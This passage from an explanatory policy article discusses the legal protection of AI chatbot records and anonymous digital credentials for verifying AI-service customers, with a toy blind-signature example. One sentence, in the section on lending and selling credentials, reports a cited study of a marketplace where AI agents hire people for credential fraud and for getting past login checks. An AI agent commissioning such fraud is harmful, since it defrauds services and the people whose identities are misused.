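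*Chatrie* did not overturn *Miller*, so investigators can probably still obtain a customer's card payments to an AI company easily. The customer's conversations with a chatbot may have stronger protection. The majority compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. Chatbot conversations fit that description well, though the Court did not consider them. Courts could still disagree about AI prompts. The lawyer Fallon notes that, before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

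If the distinction between payment records and conversations holds, investigators could get a name from a payment record with a subpoena but would need a warrant to read the conversations. Payment records would then be a convenient place to start, and someone who mainly wanted to hide that they used the service would have little protection.

Some people want stronger protection for financial records as well. A Coinbase customer challenged the IRS for collecting his cryptocurrency records without a warrant, as part of a demand covering more than 14,000 customers. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *SCOTUS rebuffs bid to protect Coinbase user data from IRS*. That left the third-party doctrine in place for such records but did not endorse it. In *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether most Americans expect no privacy in records held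 by their banks or doctors. In testimony to Congress in May 2026, Anthony cited a Cato Institute survey in which 83 percent of respondents said the government should need a warrant for financial records.

European law restricts what personal data companies may collect. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the data must be relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires laws that limit privacy to be proportionate. In 2022 the EU's highest court applied this test and struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, even though the rule was meant to help fight money laundering.

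An AI company could more easily justify a passport check for a tool that can break into computers than for a chatbot that helps with homework. It would also need a reason to keep the passport image after the check. Storing every scan by default, as IDScan does, would be hard to reconcile with the European rule.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

Companies would have fewer identity documents to lose if customers could prove they had passed a check without handing over a document each time. A *digital credential* is a statement about a person, signed by a trusted body and usually kept on the person's phone. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) describes two ways to use one. A trusted app such as Apple Wallet can release a single signed fact, for example a date of birth. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement is true, such as that someone is over 18,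 without revealing anything else.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a system based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries are introducing. It would let a website confirm that a person vouches for each visitor, without learning who the person is. An AI company could use much the same steps when someone opens an account:

1. **Identity.** A government places a signed identity credential in the wallet on the customer's phone.
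2. **Issue.** The wallet shows the credential to a separate issuer, which checks that it is valid. The phone creates some random numbers, disguises them and sends them to the issuer. The issuer signs them without seeing the originals, which is called a *blind signature*.
3. **Presentation.** The phone removes the disguise and gives one signed number, or token, to the AI company.
4. **Verification.** The AI company checks the signature against the issuer's public key and confirms that nobody has used the token there before.

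In an example with very small numbers, the issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and keeping only the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power and again keeping only the remainder after division by 33.

Suppose the phone's token is 5. The phone disguises it by picking 2 and multiplying 5 by 2³, which gives 40, or a remainder of 7 after dividing by 33. The issuer signs the 7 and gets 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The AI company checks that 14³, or 2,744, leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen 7 and 28 but not 5 or 14, so it can't recognise the token even if the AI company later reveals it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the secret power from a number as small as 33.

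To limit how many accounts one person can open, the issuer gives each person a fixed number of tokens for a set period. If a company accepts several issuers, the limits add up:

accounts per person ≤ tokens from issuer 1 + tokens from issuer 2 + …

A person can open one account if a single issuer gives each person one token, but could open 12 if three issuers each give them four.

The limit on tokens works only if the issuer can recognise a person who requests more. In Porcelli's design, the issuer knows each person by a pseudonym that their wallet generates. But under the current EU design, people can delete a pseudonym and get another, and they may have more than one wallet. The system can therefore limit tokens per pseudonym but not yet per person.

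Bans have a similar weakness, because a banned customer who returns with another token looks like a new customer. Porcelli's preferred future version would give each person one fixed pseudonym per website for each period. The company could then refuse a banned person until the period ended, without knowing their name. The pseudonym would differ between websites, which would protect lawful users but prevent AI companies from comparing lists of banned customers.

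### Revealing a name under a court order

An anonymous credential could still let a court identify a serious offender. When a customer opened an account, their phone would encrypt their name with an independent trustee's key. It would also prove, without revealing the name, that the encrypted text matched the credential. The AI company would store the encrypted text but could not read it, and a court could order the trustee to decrypt it. If five trustees each held part of the key and at least three were needed to decrypt a name, one corrupt or careless trustee could not expose anyone alone.

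Cryptographers have long studied this kind of design. *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* (2025) cites an earlier system for credentials with "optional anonymity revocation". The main objection is that a government that changed the law, or a thief who obtained enough of the key, could use a mechanism built for courts for other purposes.

In the *Chatrie* investigation, police obtained phone users' names in stages. Google first gave them location data without names for 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three. An AI company could similarly show investigators which accounts were linked before anyone learned who owned them. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that the officers, not a judge, had chosen whom to examine further and whom to name. The officers had initially asked for further data and account details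 on all 19 users. A safer system would require a judge to approve each request for a name.

### Current systems

The table is based on Porcelli's review of existing systems.

| System | What it can prove | Position in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU digital identity wallet | The holder's identity | Every member state must offer one, due by December 2026 | Websites can link repeated uses, and must register before asking |
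| EU age verification | That someone is above a certain age | Specification published; the European Commission wants it available by the end of 2026 | Proves only age |
| Privacy Pass | That a device is genuine or its user solved a puzzle | Cloudflare and Apple use it | Does not prove that there is a person |
| World | That someone is a unique person, from an iris scan | About 18 million people verified, by its own count | Relies on biometric data and one private company |

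Zero-knowledge proofs already take less than a second on a phone, but the EU's reference wallet does not turn them on. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital identity documents, so customers can't yet use a wallet to pass the companies' main checks.

Even if the companies accepted anonymous credentials, paying by card could remove much of the benefit, unless the payment method also hid the customer's name. *FC-GUARD* (2026) applies anonymous credentials to buying cryptocurrency with ordinary money, to try to keep customers anonymous while the exchange follows the law. For customers who pay by card, the most practical advantage of a credential is probably that the AI company still wouldn't need to collect passport scans.

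### Lending, selling and exclusion

Anonymous credentials do not stop people from lending or selling them. Idena, an online network, tested whether each account belonged to a different human. Some participants still let organisers use their accounts in exchange for money, and 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts by May 2022, according to research that Porcelli cites. Another study he cites found a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud and getting past login checks, at a median price of $25.

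At that price, one credential for each account in a 20,000-account network would cost $500,000. This would deter many fraudsters but perhaps not a company copying a valuable model. The price might also rise as willing sellers ran out. If each person had one fixed pseudonym, a seller whose credential led to a ban would lose their own access to that service until the period ended, giving them a reason to refuse or charge more.

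Porcelli mentions two other deterrents that have not been put into practice. One reveals a person's identity if they use their tokens too many times in one place. The other makes selling a credential risky by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. Both would also endanger honest people who made a mistake or lost control of their phone.

A credential based on EU identity wallets would exclude people outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone. It would also give governments new power, because revoking someone's identity credential could stop them from getting new tokens for every service that required one. If the government also ran the issuer, it would know who had obtained tokens, though not where they had used them. AI companies could reduce both problems by accepting several issuers, including some outside government, but each additional issuer would let one person open more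 accounts.
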